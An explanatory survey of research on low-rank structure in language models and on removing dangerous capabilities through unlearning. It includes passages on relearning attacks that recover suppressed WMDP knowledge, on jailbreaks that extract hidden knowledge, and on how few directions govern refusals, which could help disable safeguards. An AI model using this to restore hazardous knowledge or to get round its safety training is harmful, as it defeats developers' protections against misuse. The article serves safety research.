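# Low-rank structure in language models and the removal of dangerous capabilities

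## What low rank means and how removal is tested

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Training on very large amounts of text gives the model many capabilities, and some of them are dangerous, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers would like to remove a dangerous capability and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Researchers call this unlearning. How well it can work depends partly on how a model stores what it has learned. Much recent research suggests that many behaviours depend on surprisingly few directions in the model's internal state, or change after a very small edit to its weights. This kind of structure is called low rank.

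It is unclear whether low rank makes a capability easier to remove. A small edit might be enough to remove a low-rank capability, but another small edit may also be enough to restore it.

### Activations, directions and rank

As a language model processes text, it computes lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. The most important list is the residual stream, a running total that each layer takes its input from and adds its output to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives this account of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in many of the experiments below, the stream has 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which passes each token's numbers through simple units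 called neurons. Both parts work mainly by multiplying their input by weight matrices, which are grids of numbers learned during training and fixed afterwards.

A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a vector v of length one. The dot product v·h measures how far some activations h extend along v. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The projection of h onto v, (v·h)v, is the part of h that lies along v.

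For example, if h = (3, 0, 3) and v = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), their dot product is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, so the projection of h onto v is 3v = (2, 2, 1). Subtracting this from h leaves (1, −2, 2), whose dot product with v is zero, so nothing along v is left. The subtraction removed only one direction, but it changed all three coordinates, including the one that started at zero.

Several directions together span a subspace, the set of points reachable by combining them. If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular directions of length one, then P = QQᵀ projects onto their subspace. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) uses this projection to define two tests. A subspace is sufficient for a task if the model still performs well when Ph replaces h, and necessary if performance drops to near chance when h − Ph replaces h. An algorithmic core is a small subspace that passes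 both tests and recurs across separately trained models.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its outputs. A rank-one matrix has the form baᵀ, so it takes the dot product of an input x with a and multiplies b by the result. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by strength, and the sum of the strongest r pieces is the closest approximation of rank r. Applying this decomposition to a table of activations, with one row per token and the average row subtracted, gives the principal components, which are the axes along which the activations vary most, then next most, and so on. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for the MLP activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The first few components, called dominant, held the overwhelming majority of the variance, and many minor components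 held the rest. A component with little variance can still have a large effect on behaviour, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

### Three claims about concentration

Rank matters for weights as well as activations. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, normally updates every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that trains fewer parameters. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds a trainable product BA, called a low-rank adapter, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the rank of the adapter. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

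A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-one adapter for it has 8,192 (4,096 each in A and B), or about 0.05% as many. Very low ranks are often enough in practice. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3, whose stream has 12,288 dimensions, to a new task.

Results like this one may suggest that a behaviour is "small", which could mean three different things: the behaviour depends on few activation directions, a low-rank weight update is enough to change it, or it depends on few individual weights. None of these claims implies another.

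A low-rank update can change every weight in a matrix. The 8,192 numbers of a rank-one adapter multiply out to a full matrix, which in general changes all 16.8 million entries of the original. An update that changes few weights can also have high rank. Changing only the diagonal entries alters 4,096 weights, half as many as the numbers in the rank-one adapter, but this update has rank 4,096 and affects the output in every direction.

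A low-rank update also does not show that a behaviour uses few directions. A change along one direction early in a model can trigger a long computation that uses hundreds of others. GPT-3 already had much of the ability that its adapters appeared to add. The update's low rank describes the difference between a model that could nearly perform a task and one that can, so it does not show how large the underlying ability is.

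The inference from few directions to a low-rank update comes closest to being valid. If a behaviour needs the direction v, one can switch it off by replacing each matrix W that adds to the residual stream with W − vvᵀW, a rank-one change that stops W from producing any output along v. It does not follow that a low-rank update can create the behaviour. For example, a model's answer to a yes-or-no question about chemistry may depend on a single direction in the last layer, the one that separates "yes" from "no", but this does not imply that a rank-one update could teach the model chemistry.

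A capability that uses few directions in a model's activations does not necessarily use few weights. Schiffman trained three small transformers on the same task from different random starting points. In each, a three-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional activations was necessary and sufficient, and the three subspaces carried almost identical information. But the models' weights had a cosine similarity near zero, about what one would expect of unrelated lists of numbers. Finding the subspace therefore did not identify any particular set of weights.

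A behavior can also be concentrated in a small number of neurons, which is a different property. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of plain MLP neurons are as sparse as circuits made of the learned features that interpretability researchers usually prefer. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. Even a hundred neurons can have many weights, though. In a model 4,096 wide, each neuron has at least 8,192 weights of its own, so a hundred have more than 800,000.

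### Superposition

Deleting v in the worked example did no harm because nothing else used v. In a language model, something else probably would use it because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as a text being in French, that corresponds to a direction in the activations.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in very small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. This caused interference, because activity in one feature looked like slight activity in its neighbours.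 Rare features cause little interference because two of them are seldom active together. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so a large space has far more room than a plane.

Overlap between features makes clean deletion doubtful. Shi and colleagues describe an even smaller case, three features in a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart. Deleting the direction of the first feature also destroys information about the other two. Each loses a quarter of its squared length, and they now point in exactly opposite directions. If only one of them is active, the sign still shows which one it is. If both are equally active, they cancel, and the activations look the same as if neither were present, although the two cases were distinct before the deletion.

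The problem is less severe in a wide model. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound for the total squared overlap among d directions in m dimensions, d(d − m)/m. If 100,000 features spread out evenly in 4,096 dimensions, this gives a typical overlap of about 0.015, and deleting one feature would barely affect any other. But it seems plausible that features for related subjects lie closer together. The damage from deleting dangerous virology would then fall mostly on ordinary virology.

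Researchers dispute how well superposition describes real language models. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the best-known evidence for it, neurons that respond to unrelated things, had other and mostly fixable causes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. These objections are serious, but they concern neurons, and many of the edits in question act on the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, doubts superposition in those neurons but still expects something like it in the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap also found that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, so a fact can be hard to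 remove even when individual neurons are easy to interpret.

### What counts as removal

A removal method must eliminate the capability, leave the rest of the model as it was, and make relearning fail. Relearning means fine-tuning the edited model to recover the capability. It fails if this takes an attacker at least as much training as teaching the capability to a model that never had it.

The relearning requirement separates removal from suppression. Suppression stops a capability from showing, as when developers train a model to refuse certain requests, while removal leaves little to recover. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) makes this distinction precise. An unlearning method has fully removed the answer to an unguessable question, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, only if the edited weights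 have zero mutual information with the answer. This means that the weights after unlearning would be the same if the true year had been 1949, apart from the ordinary randomness of training.

For the other two demands, researchers use a forget set, the data whose influence should disappear, and a retain set, on which the model should stay the same. Many methods train on both sets at once and minimise a forget loss plus a constant times a retain loss.

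The usual test for dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues built with experts in biology, chemistry and computer security and described in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Its questions offer four choices, so a model that guesses scores 25%. They cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge rather than the knowledge itself, since publishing that would help attackers. Li and colleagues describe 4,157 questions, but the version now in use is smaller. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) reports about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score does not show that it could help, because it may be unable to combine the pieces. A score far below 25% is also suspicious, because a model can hardly avoid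 the right answers consistently without some information about them.

Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method that works through directions. They take the activations for a prompt that describes the model as a novice at some topic, subtract those for a prompt that describes it as an expert, and train the model to shift its activations along this difference whenever it processes hazardous text. On Zephyr-7B, the biology score fell from 65.5% to 29.3% and the cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Within MMLU, college biology and computer science held up, but virology and computer security dropped sharply. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, so nothing in training distinguished dangerous virology from introductory virology. Li and colleagues had prepared retain sets on the neighbouring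 subjects, but the method did better without them, because text so close to the forget set risked teaching the hazardous knowledge again.

### The relearning test

A score near 25% shows that the model no longer gives the answers, but the knowledge may still be in its weights. Li and colleagues checked for this by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the edited model's activations. The probes did little better than chance, and they took this as evidence that the method does more than mask the knowledge. Deeb and Roger disagree because they think such probes are too weak to detect everything in the weights. They cite RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), a related method from Li's group that pushes activations towards a random direction. Probes fail to find the knowledge in RMU models, but people have extracted it with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get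 around a model's safeguards.

If an edited model quickly scores well after fine-tuning on the forget set, it may have recovered the facts or simply learned them from the training data. Deeb and Roger distinguish the two by splitting the forget set. They choose facts that are independent of each other, divide them at random into two parts, T and V, and apply the unlearning method to both. They then fine-tune the model on T, as an attacker would, and measure its accuracy on V. Because T does not reveal the facts in V, if accuracy on V rises, those facts must still have been in the weights.

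Many WMDP questions draw on the same piece of information or test a skill, so Deeb and Roger filtered the benchmark to make the questions more independent of one another. They used four fifths of each dataset (628 questions) as T and the remaining 157 questions as V. They unlearned from plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that a method could not pass by impairing the model in only one format. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after this retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining.

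For facts that the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method tested, including RMU, in runs where the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on the retain set. The rate can't be expected to reach zero, even when the facts have been removed. If the original model scores 60%, a model that has truly lost the facts will still score 25% by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of about 42%. Even so, 88% is much closer to full recovery than to 42%.

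Xiao and colleagues later ran the same kind of test on Llama-3.1-8B, where RMU looked successful on one demand but failed the others. It cut the cybersecurity score from 57.6% to 28.7%, close to chance, but it also cut the MMLU score heavily, from 65.1% to 52.8%. After the attacker's fine-tuning, the cybersecurity score rose back to 54.6%.

The test can show that a method only suppressed a capability, but it cannot quite show that a method removed one, because a stronger attack might still raise accuracy on V. The test also suits facts better than skills, which are hard to divide into independent parts, and much of what makes a model useful for a cyberattack is skill. Still, a different kind of evidence also suggests suppression. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined the neurons of publicly available models after unlearning on the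 cybersecurity part of WMDP, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

How much this matters depends on who holds the weights. Li and colleagues designed their method for closed models, which users reach only through a company's servers. The company controls any fine-tuning it offers and can repeat the unlearning before serving the fine-tuned model, so suppression that survives clever prompting may be enough. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further on any data, and the developer can't prevent this or recall the copies. Xiao and colleagues put open-weight models only six to twelve months behind the best closed models, so the capabilities to be removed are substantial. Fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can also reverse the unlearning, so users may undo it without intending to.

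## Small subspaces that carry a computation

If a dangerous capability depends on only a few directions in a model's activations, a developer could try to remove it by deleting those directions. Finding them is difficult. The directions along which activations vary most are easy to compute, but many of them may have nothing to do with the capability. Schiffman developed Algorithmic Core Extraction (ACE) to find the directions that matter for a given task, and tried it on four tasks. In each one, a small subspace was enough to perform the task, but destroying the ability sometimes required deleting a much larger subspace.

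### How core extraction works

ACE is based on an idea from control theory. The internal state of a linear system may have parts that no input can affect and parts that have no effect on the output. Deleting both doesn't change what the system does. Transformers are not linear, so this exact decomposition doesn't exist for them, but ACE applies the same principle by looking for directions that are both active (the activations vary along them) and relevant (moving the activations along them changes the output).

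One first picks a layer, runs the model on N inputs, and records the activations at that layer. Subtracting their average gives a matrix H with N rows and D columns, where D is the width of the model. One also picks K numbers that measure the model's behaviour on the task, such as its scores (logits) for the possible answers. For each input, one then computes the gradient of each number, which is the rate at which the number changes as the activations change. These gradients are the rows of the Jacobian matrix J, which has NK rows and D columns.

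The product HJᵀ combines activity and relevance. Each entry is the dot product of one input's activations with one gradient, so it estimates how much an output would change if one added those activations to the model's state. The singular value decomposition HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ separates this matrix into patterns ordered by strength. Each column of U has one entry per input, so the first r columns must be multiplied by Hᵀ to get vectors in activation space. These r vectors span the candidate core. Making them perpendicular and of length one gives the columns of Q in the projection P = QQᵀ from the previous section.

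For example, suppose a model has only two dimensions, and its activations have 100 times as much variance along the first axis as along the second. If the output depends only on the second coordinate, every gradient points along the second axis. ACE then returns that axis, even though it has only 1% of the variance, whereas principal component analysis would return the first axis. If the output is equally sensitive to both coordinates, ACE returns a direction proportional to (100, 1), because movement along the first axis causes nearly all the variation in the output.

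Some familiar methods are special cases of ACE. It reduces to principal component analysis when the output is equally sensitive to every direction. With two classes of prompts and a linear readout fitted by least squares, the first ACE direction is the average activation for one class minus the average for the other. Researchers often use this difference of means to steer models.

The candidate core must then pass the two tests from the previous section, which run the model with only the core and then without it. On language models, Schiffman added a third test, which flips the core by reversing the sign of the activations' deviation from their average within it. Only H and J determine the order of the directions, so a small core is not guaranteed to pass. However, the tests helped set the cutoff r in two of the four experiments.

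The choice of outputs also limits the size of a core. If the outputs are a linear function of the activations, the core cannot have more dimensions than there are independent outputs. A task with four possible answers would then have a core of at most four dimensions, regardless of how the model works internally.

### The same core in different coordinates

The simplest experiment used the three small transformers from the previous section, which were trained to predict a Markov chain, a random process in which each state depends only on the one before it. The chain had four states, and at each step it stayed put with probability 0.75 or moved to the next state with probability 0.25. The best possible accuracy is therefore 75%. Each transformer reached 74.8%, and did so again when Schiffman kept only its three-dimensional core. Removing the core reduced accuracy to between 23.7% and 26.1%,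 close to the 25% expected by chance. In a larger set of 12 such models, deleting a random three-dimensional subspace had no effect.

The cores lay in nearly perpendicular parts of the activation space, at angles of 76 to 89 degrees to one another. Schiffman compared them using canonical correlation analysis, which looks for combinations of two sets of measurements that rise and fall together. The correlations between cores ranged from 0.93 to 0.999. The first two of the three comparisons are weak evidence, since random subspaces of these models also gave averages of 0.89 and 0.65. The third is stronger evidence, because the average was 0.95 for the cores and only 0.16 for random subspaces. A linear map that predicts the core's next state from its current one also had nearly the same eigenvalues as the Markov chain. Eigenvalues determine how a linear system evolves, so the three models seem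 to have learned the same dynamics in different coordinates.

These cores have three dimensions, which is not very surprising because four points around their average span at most three. The finding that the directions differ from one training run to the next is more useful for removal. A developer who found a capability's core in one model could not delete the same directions from another and would have to extract the core again.

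### Cores that grow during training

The second task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53, so that 40 + 20 gives 7. Networks that learn this kind of task often show grokking, in which they answer the training examples perfectly long before they can answer new ones. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers, each 128 dimensions wide, on half of the 2,809 possible pairs. All three had generalised after about 800 passes through the training data (epochs), and a subspace that passed both tests appeared at the same point.

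The core performs addition by rotation. It represents a number a as the angle 2πka/53, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and because angles repeat after a full turn, the result is the sum modulo 53. There are 26 distinct frequencies. Each needs two dimensions, and any one would be enough in principle.

Schiffman continued training to epoch 20,000 with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50, and the number of frequencies in use rose towards 26. Schiffman also copied each network at epoch 900 and trained the copies without weight decay, and their cores stayed compact.

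The growth comes only from the removal test. The number of dimensions that had to be removed before performance fell to chance rose sharply, reaching an average of 18 by epoch 2,000. The number that preserves performance stayed roughly constant and averaged 10 at that epoch. A core in this experiment had to be large enough to pass both tests, so the figure of 50 mostly reflects how many dimensions must be removed to destroy the ability.

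### Why weight decay can spread a computation

A penalty on large weights makes a representation bigger because it applies to the squares of the weights. A fixed total has a smaller sum of squares when it is spread over many small numbers than when it is all in one.

In Schiffman's derivation, each frequency k is a mode with an amplitude αₖ ≥ 0. The margin is the amount by which the score of the right answer exceeds that of a wrong one. Mode k adds αₖψₖ to the margin, where ψₖ = 1 − cos(2πk/53). If the modes use nearly perpendicular sets of weights, the squared norm of the weights is about ‖α‖², the sum of the squared amplitudes. Once the network fits its training data, weight decay is the main force still acting on it, and training approximately solves this problem:

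minimise ‖α‖² subject to α·ψ ≥ δ,

where δ is the margin that the network has to maintain. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that α·ψ ≤ ‖α‖‖ψ‖, so ‖α‖² can be no smaller than δ²/‖ψ‖². It reaches this minimum only when α is proportional to ψ, that is, at α = δψ/‖ψ‖². Every ψₖ is positive, so the cheapest solution uses every mode. For a modulus of 53, ‖ψ‖² is 39.75, while the best single mode has a ψₖ² of about 4. Using all 26 modes therefore costs about a tenth as much as using only the best one.

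When a network splits a computation evenly between two modes, deleting one may not change its accuracy. Let ψ = (1, 1), and let the required margin be 1. A network that uses one mode needs amplitudes (1, 0), with a squared norm of 1. A network that uses both needs only (½, ½), with a squared norm of ½, so weight decay favours the even split. Deleting one mode halves the margin, but the right answer still has the highest score, so either mode is sufficient without the other. With n equal modes, the last one left would still contribute 1/n of the margin.

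Using all 26 frequencies also widens the gap between the right answer and its rivals, so the frequencies are not fully redundant. With a single frequency of amplitude 1, the right answer beats its closest rival by only 1 − cos(2π/53), or about 0.007. If the network divides the same squared norm equally among all 26 frequencies, the right answer beats every rival by about 5.2. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved a related result without assuming separate modes. In a wide enough network with one hidden layer and a quadratic activation function, any solution with the largest possible margin for its norm uses every frequency. The theorem uses a different norm from ordinary weight decay. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) also point out in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* that it describes the best solution, not when the structure forms.

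Schiffman tested the derivation's prediction that, after memorisation, the margin should grow faster and generalisation should come sooner when weight decay is stronger and when more modes share the computation. A curve fitted to networks with moduli from 31 to 101 gives a delay of about 1,900 steps for a modulus of 53 and 890 for a modulus of 101. Networks with moduli of 11, 13 and 17 did not generalise within 50,000 steps. A larger modulus also means more training data, but adding examples at a fixed modulus of 31 did not shorten the delay nearly as much as expected if the amount of data alone explained the effect. This is fairly good evidence that redundancy drives the effect in this task.

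Weight decay may not spread computations in general. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) shows that it can do the opposite in attention layers, which contain products of two weight matrices. Penalising the squared entries of both factors is equivalent to penalising the sum of the product's singular values. Under this penalty, splitting a computation evenly between two equal modes has no advantage, since ½ + ½ = 1. If one mode is even slightly better, the solution with the lowest penalty uses only that mode.

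*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes weight decay as pruning noise and leaving a sparser representation. The network can still be redundant if the sparsity is within neurons. In the paper's network for addition modulo 23, each of the 512 neurons used a single frequency, but together they covered all 11. The derivation also may not apply to large language models, because it assumes that the training loss is close to zero, so that weight decay dominates. A model that is still learning to predict varied text doesn't meet this condition.

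### One axis for subject–verb agreement

Schiffman then studied six pretrained language models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject after phrases such as "The key to the cabinets", where the noun nearest the verb differs in number from the subject. The output for ACE was a single score, the logits of "are" and "were" minus those of "is" and "was". Schiffman measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt with a plural subject scores higher than a randomly chosen one with a singular subject. The AUC is 1 for a perfect model, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a model that scores every singular prompt above every plural one.

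In every model, the core was a single axis. The intact models had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.93. Keeping only the axis raised the AUCs to between 0.92 and 1.00, deleting it lowered them to between 0.10 and 0.24, and flipping it lowered them to between 0.02 and 0.09. After "The key next to the cabinets", flipping the axis cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. When Schiffman steered along the axis during free generation, GPT-2 Medium wrote "all men is created equal". The errors also affected verbs other than the four that defined the score.

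The AUCs after deletion are well below 0.5, so the models still had some information about grammatical number. The second noun in these prompts has the opposite number to the subject, and it probably still influenced the verb. This would also explain why the models did better with the axis alone.

This is the clearest case of a behaviour that depends on one direction, but that direction lies at least seven eighths of the way through each model. By then the model has probably identified the subject, and the direction carries the result. Arora and colleagues needed about a hundred neurons to control the same behaviour, and identifying subjects also requires a good deal of general grammar.

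Other researchers have found small subspaces for comparably narrow behaviours. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) altered where a model breaks lines of text by changing six dimensions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that a signal for whether an answer is correct has its causal effect within at most five dimensions, though steering along it changed results by only 3 to 10 percentage points. *Talking Heads* (2024) found that some attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, pass information to each other through subspaces of one or two dimensions. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that one dimension can steer the refusals that come from safety training.

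### Indirect objects

The last task, indirect object identification, has more steps. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". It has to identify both names, detect which one occurs twice and output the other. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced this behavior in GPT-2 Small to a circuit of attention heads.

Schiffman used pairs of prompts that differed only in which name appeared twice. In the activations for the last word, ACE found subspaces of 7 to 21 dimensions that were enough to perform the task in the same six language models. Flipping them reversed the answer almost every time, but deleting them had very little effect in most of the models, with AUCs of 0.80 to 1.00 afterwards. Someone who had tried only steering might well have concluded that the whole computation ran through these subspaces.

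The computation also passes through the position of the repeated name, so Schiffman extracted a core there too, at an earlier layer, and added up the dimensions at both positions. Schiffman classed a pair of cores as sufficient if each core preserved the behaviour on its own and reversed it when flipped, and as also necessary if deleting both lowered the AUC to 0.55 or less. The sufficient pairs had 6 to 51 dimensions in total, and the pairs that were also necessary had 16 to 143.

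| Model | Width | Dimensions sufficient | Dimensions to delete | AUC after deletion, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 6 | 16 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 24 | 49 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 23 | 62 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 24 | 67 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 26 | 143 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,120 | 51 | 108 | 0.68 |

The larger numbers are probably still too low, because they come from the same prompts that set the cutoff. On prompts with new names and sentence frames, deleting the cores left AUCs of up to 0.69, so some of the ability survived. Even so, deleting the cores removed far more of the ability than deleting random subspaces of the same size, which had almost no effect.

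Swapping the core at the repeated name changes the core at the last word, and a linear map fitted to ordinary activations predicted 61% to 87% of that change. Maps taken from other models predicted 60% on average, compared with 77% for a model's own map. As with the Markov chain, the computation recurs across models even though the directions differ.

### Why deletion takes more than steering

Simple arithmetic explains part of the gap between the effects of flipping a subspace and deleting it. Suppose the right answer leads by a margin m, a subspace contributes c of that margin, and the rest of the model does not react to an intervention. Deleting the subspace leaves a margin of m − c, and flipping its sign leaves m − 2c. Flipping therefore reverses the answer once the subspace carries more than half of the margin, whereas deletion eliminates the margin only if the subspace carries all of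 it. If ten modes contribute equally, flipping six reverses the answer, but all ten must be deleted to eliminate the margin.

Steering can work with even fewer modes, because it can push a mode to any strength, whereas deletion can only set the mode's contribution to zero. Driving one of the ten modes in the opposite direction at more than nine times its normal strength would outweigh the other nine, although so strong a push might also disrupt other behaviour. The subspace that is enough to steer a behaviour can therefore be much smaller than the one a developer must delete to end it.

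AUC depends on the order of the scores and not on their size, so a deletion that cut every margin by 90% would leave it unchanged. This makes AUC a suitable measure here, because later fine-tuning could amplify a weak signal that still points to the right answer.

In real models, the other parts react when one part is deleted. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in the indirect object circuit of GPT-2 Small, where three attention heads help write the right name to the output. Deleting these heads changed the model's margin, originally 2.57, by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Deleting the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Such backups may have almost no effect in the intact model, so a search for the parts that matter there could miss them.

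Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a different explanation of such compensation. They argue that the compensating parts were opposing the deleted part all along, rather than switching on when it is missing. Suppose that one part adds 3 to the margin, a counterweight that responds to it subtracts 1, and everything else adds 1, for a total of 3. Deleting the first part also removes the counterweight's effect, so the margin falls to 1. The margin drops by only 2, although the deleted part was contributing 3.

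Ahmad and colleagues tested this on judgements of whether a statement is true, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. One or two neurons in each model had a large effect. Replacing their activations with those for the opposite statement cut the right verdict's lead by 53% to 57%, so the right verdict still led on average. Of 81 other directions that these neurons could influence, 52 counteracted the neurons' signal and 16 reinforced it. The sample favoured directions with an obvious connection to truth or falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. How strongly the directions responded was partly predictable from the weights alone. If this is right, a developer could look for at least some of the compensation before deleting anything.

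Deleting a direction may also fail to delete the information. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained linear probes to read a quantity that small sequence models were tracking, such as whether the number of ones so far was odd. Jiang then deleted the direction a probe had found and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe was as accurate as the old one in nearly every case, so the information was available in other directions too. On two of the tasks, deleting one direction reduced the models' performance by at most 4.9%.

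Jiang then kept deleting directions until no linear probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. On those two tasks this took an average of 66 to 100 directions, depending on the model. In nine of ten combinations of task and model, these deletions removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance, while deleting random subspaces of the same size removed less than 4%. So the models depended on the information, but deleting a single direction was too weak a test to show it.

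A core that passes Schiffman's deletion test can have the same weakness. The test shows that the model, as it stands, fails without the core, but the remaining dimensions may still hold information about the task, as Schiffman acknowledges. An attacker might fine-tune the model to use that information.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an illusion in which changing a subspace has the expected effect on the output by activating a normally dormant pathway. A direction found by steering alone may therefore play little part in the model's ordinary behaviour, and deleting it would then achieve little.

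### How far the results reach

All four of Schiffman's tasks are narrow and have known answers. None is a dangerous capability, and the paper leaves safety-critical behaviours to future work. Planning a cyberattack, for example, presumably involves many more steps than picking a name, so its core would probably be larger, if it has one at all. Even for picking a name, deleting the small core at the last word was not enough.

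ACE also requires someone to express the capability as a few numbers before computing any gradients. This is easy for verbs but hard for knowledge of virology. One could use the logits of the letters A to D on the WMDP questions, but the result might well be a subspace for choosing among letters. Deleting that subspace would stop the model from answering multiple-choice questions on any subject without removing its knowledge of virology.

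Schiffman scored these deletions only on the target task, so it is also unclear how much they harm the rest of the model. In the worst case, GPT-2 Medium, the larger of the two cores takes up 37 of 1,024 dimensions, so deleting it would remove only about 4% of the squared length of a feature with a random direction. But features for related tasks could lose far more if they share these dimensions through superposition.

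Schiffman warns that the same procedure could weaken a safeguard that depends on a few directions, and that anyone who has a model's weights could carry it out with few resources. Disabling a safeguard is also easier than removing a dangerous capability, because an attacker may only need to steer the model past the safeguard, while a developer has to find every direction that could still support the capability. Some evidence suggests that producing harmful answers depends on a small share of a model's weights, but depending on few weights is different from depending on few directions, so this evidence does not imply that the capability has a small core.

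## Low-rank weight changes that add or take away a behaviour

A developer can also edit a model's weights without first finding the directions that a capability uses. The developer limits the size of the edit and uses training to find it. Very small edits can greatly improve a model's performance, and rank-two edits can make a model fail at a chosen task. In most cases, the edit seems to change whether the model uses an ability it already has.

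### Fine-tuning in a random subspace

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how many free parameters fine-tuning needs. Let θ₀ be the list of all D weights of a pretrained model. They chose a random linear map P from d dimensions to D, kept it fixed, and trained only a short list z of d numbers, so that the weights were

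θ = θ₀ + Pz.

The list z starts at zero, so training begins at the original model. They then searched for the smallest d at which the model reached 90% of full fine-tuning's score. This number, d₉₀, is an upper estimate of the task's intrinsic dimension, the fewest parameters needed to solve it.

For RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million parameters, d₉₀ was 207 for judging whether one sentence paraphrases another. It was 774 for judging whether two questions mean the same thing, although that task has about 363,000 training examples. The threshold is fairly lenient because it is 90% of full fine-tuning's score rather than 90% of the improvement from fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning reaches 85%, 76.5% is enough, and guessing on a balanced two-way question already gives 50%.

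Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured d₉₀ during pretraining. It kept falling on all six tasks they tried, although pretraining included none of them. Larger models also tended to have a lower d₉₀. Both results make sense if pretraining supplies more and more of the ability and d₉₀ measures only what is left for fine-tuning to add, rather than the size of the ability itself.

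The subspace was also random, so it can't show where the model stores the ability. Another random subspace would presumably have worked about as well. This kind of update also doesn't have low rank. A combination of 207 random directions in weight space changes nearly every weight, and the change to each matrix generally has full rank.

LoRA instead limits the rank of the weight change. Hu and colleagues used it to adapt two types of attention matrix in GPT-3 to turn questions into database queries, and accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. They also compared a rank-four update in one layer with the original matrix. The original matrix had a norm (a measure of overall size) of 0.32 along the directions that the update used, compared with 0.02 along random directions and 21.67 along its own strongest directions. The update had a norm of 6.91, more than 20 times the original 0.32.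 It therefore seems to have amplified features that the model had already learned but used only weakly. They did not expect low ranks to suffice for every task, and gave the example of a task in a language that the model had not seen in pretraining.

### How small an adapter can be

LoRA trains millions of numbers even at rank one. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, *How Low Can You Go* (2026) puts the figure at about 2.5 million. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced a much smaller adapter called TinyLoRA. It takes the strongest r pieces of a frozen matrix's singular value decomposition, UΣVᵀ, and adds the update

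UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

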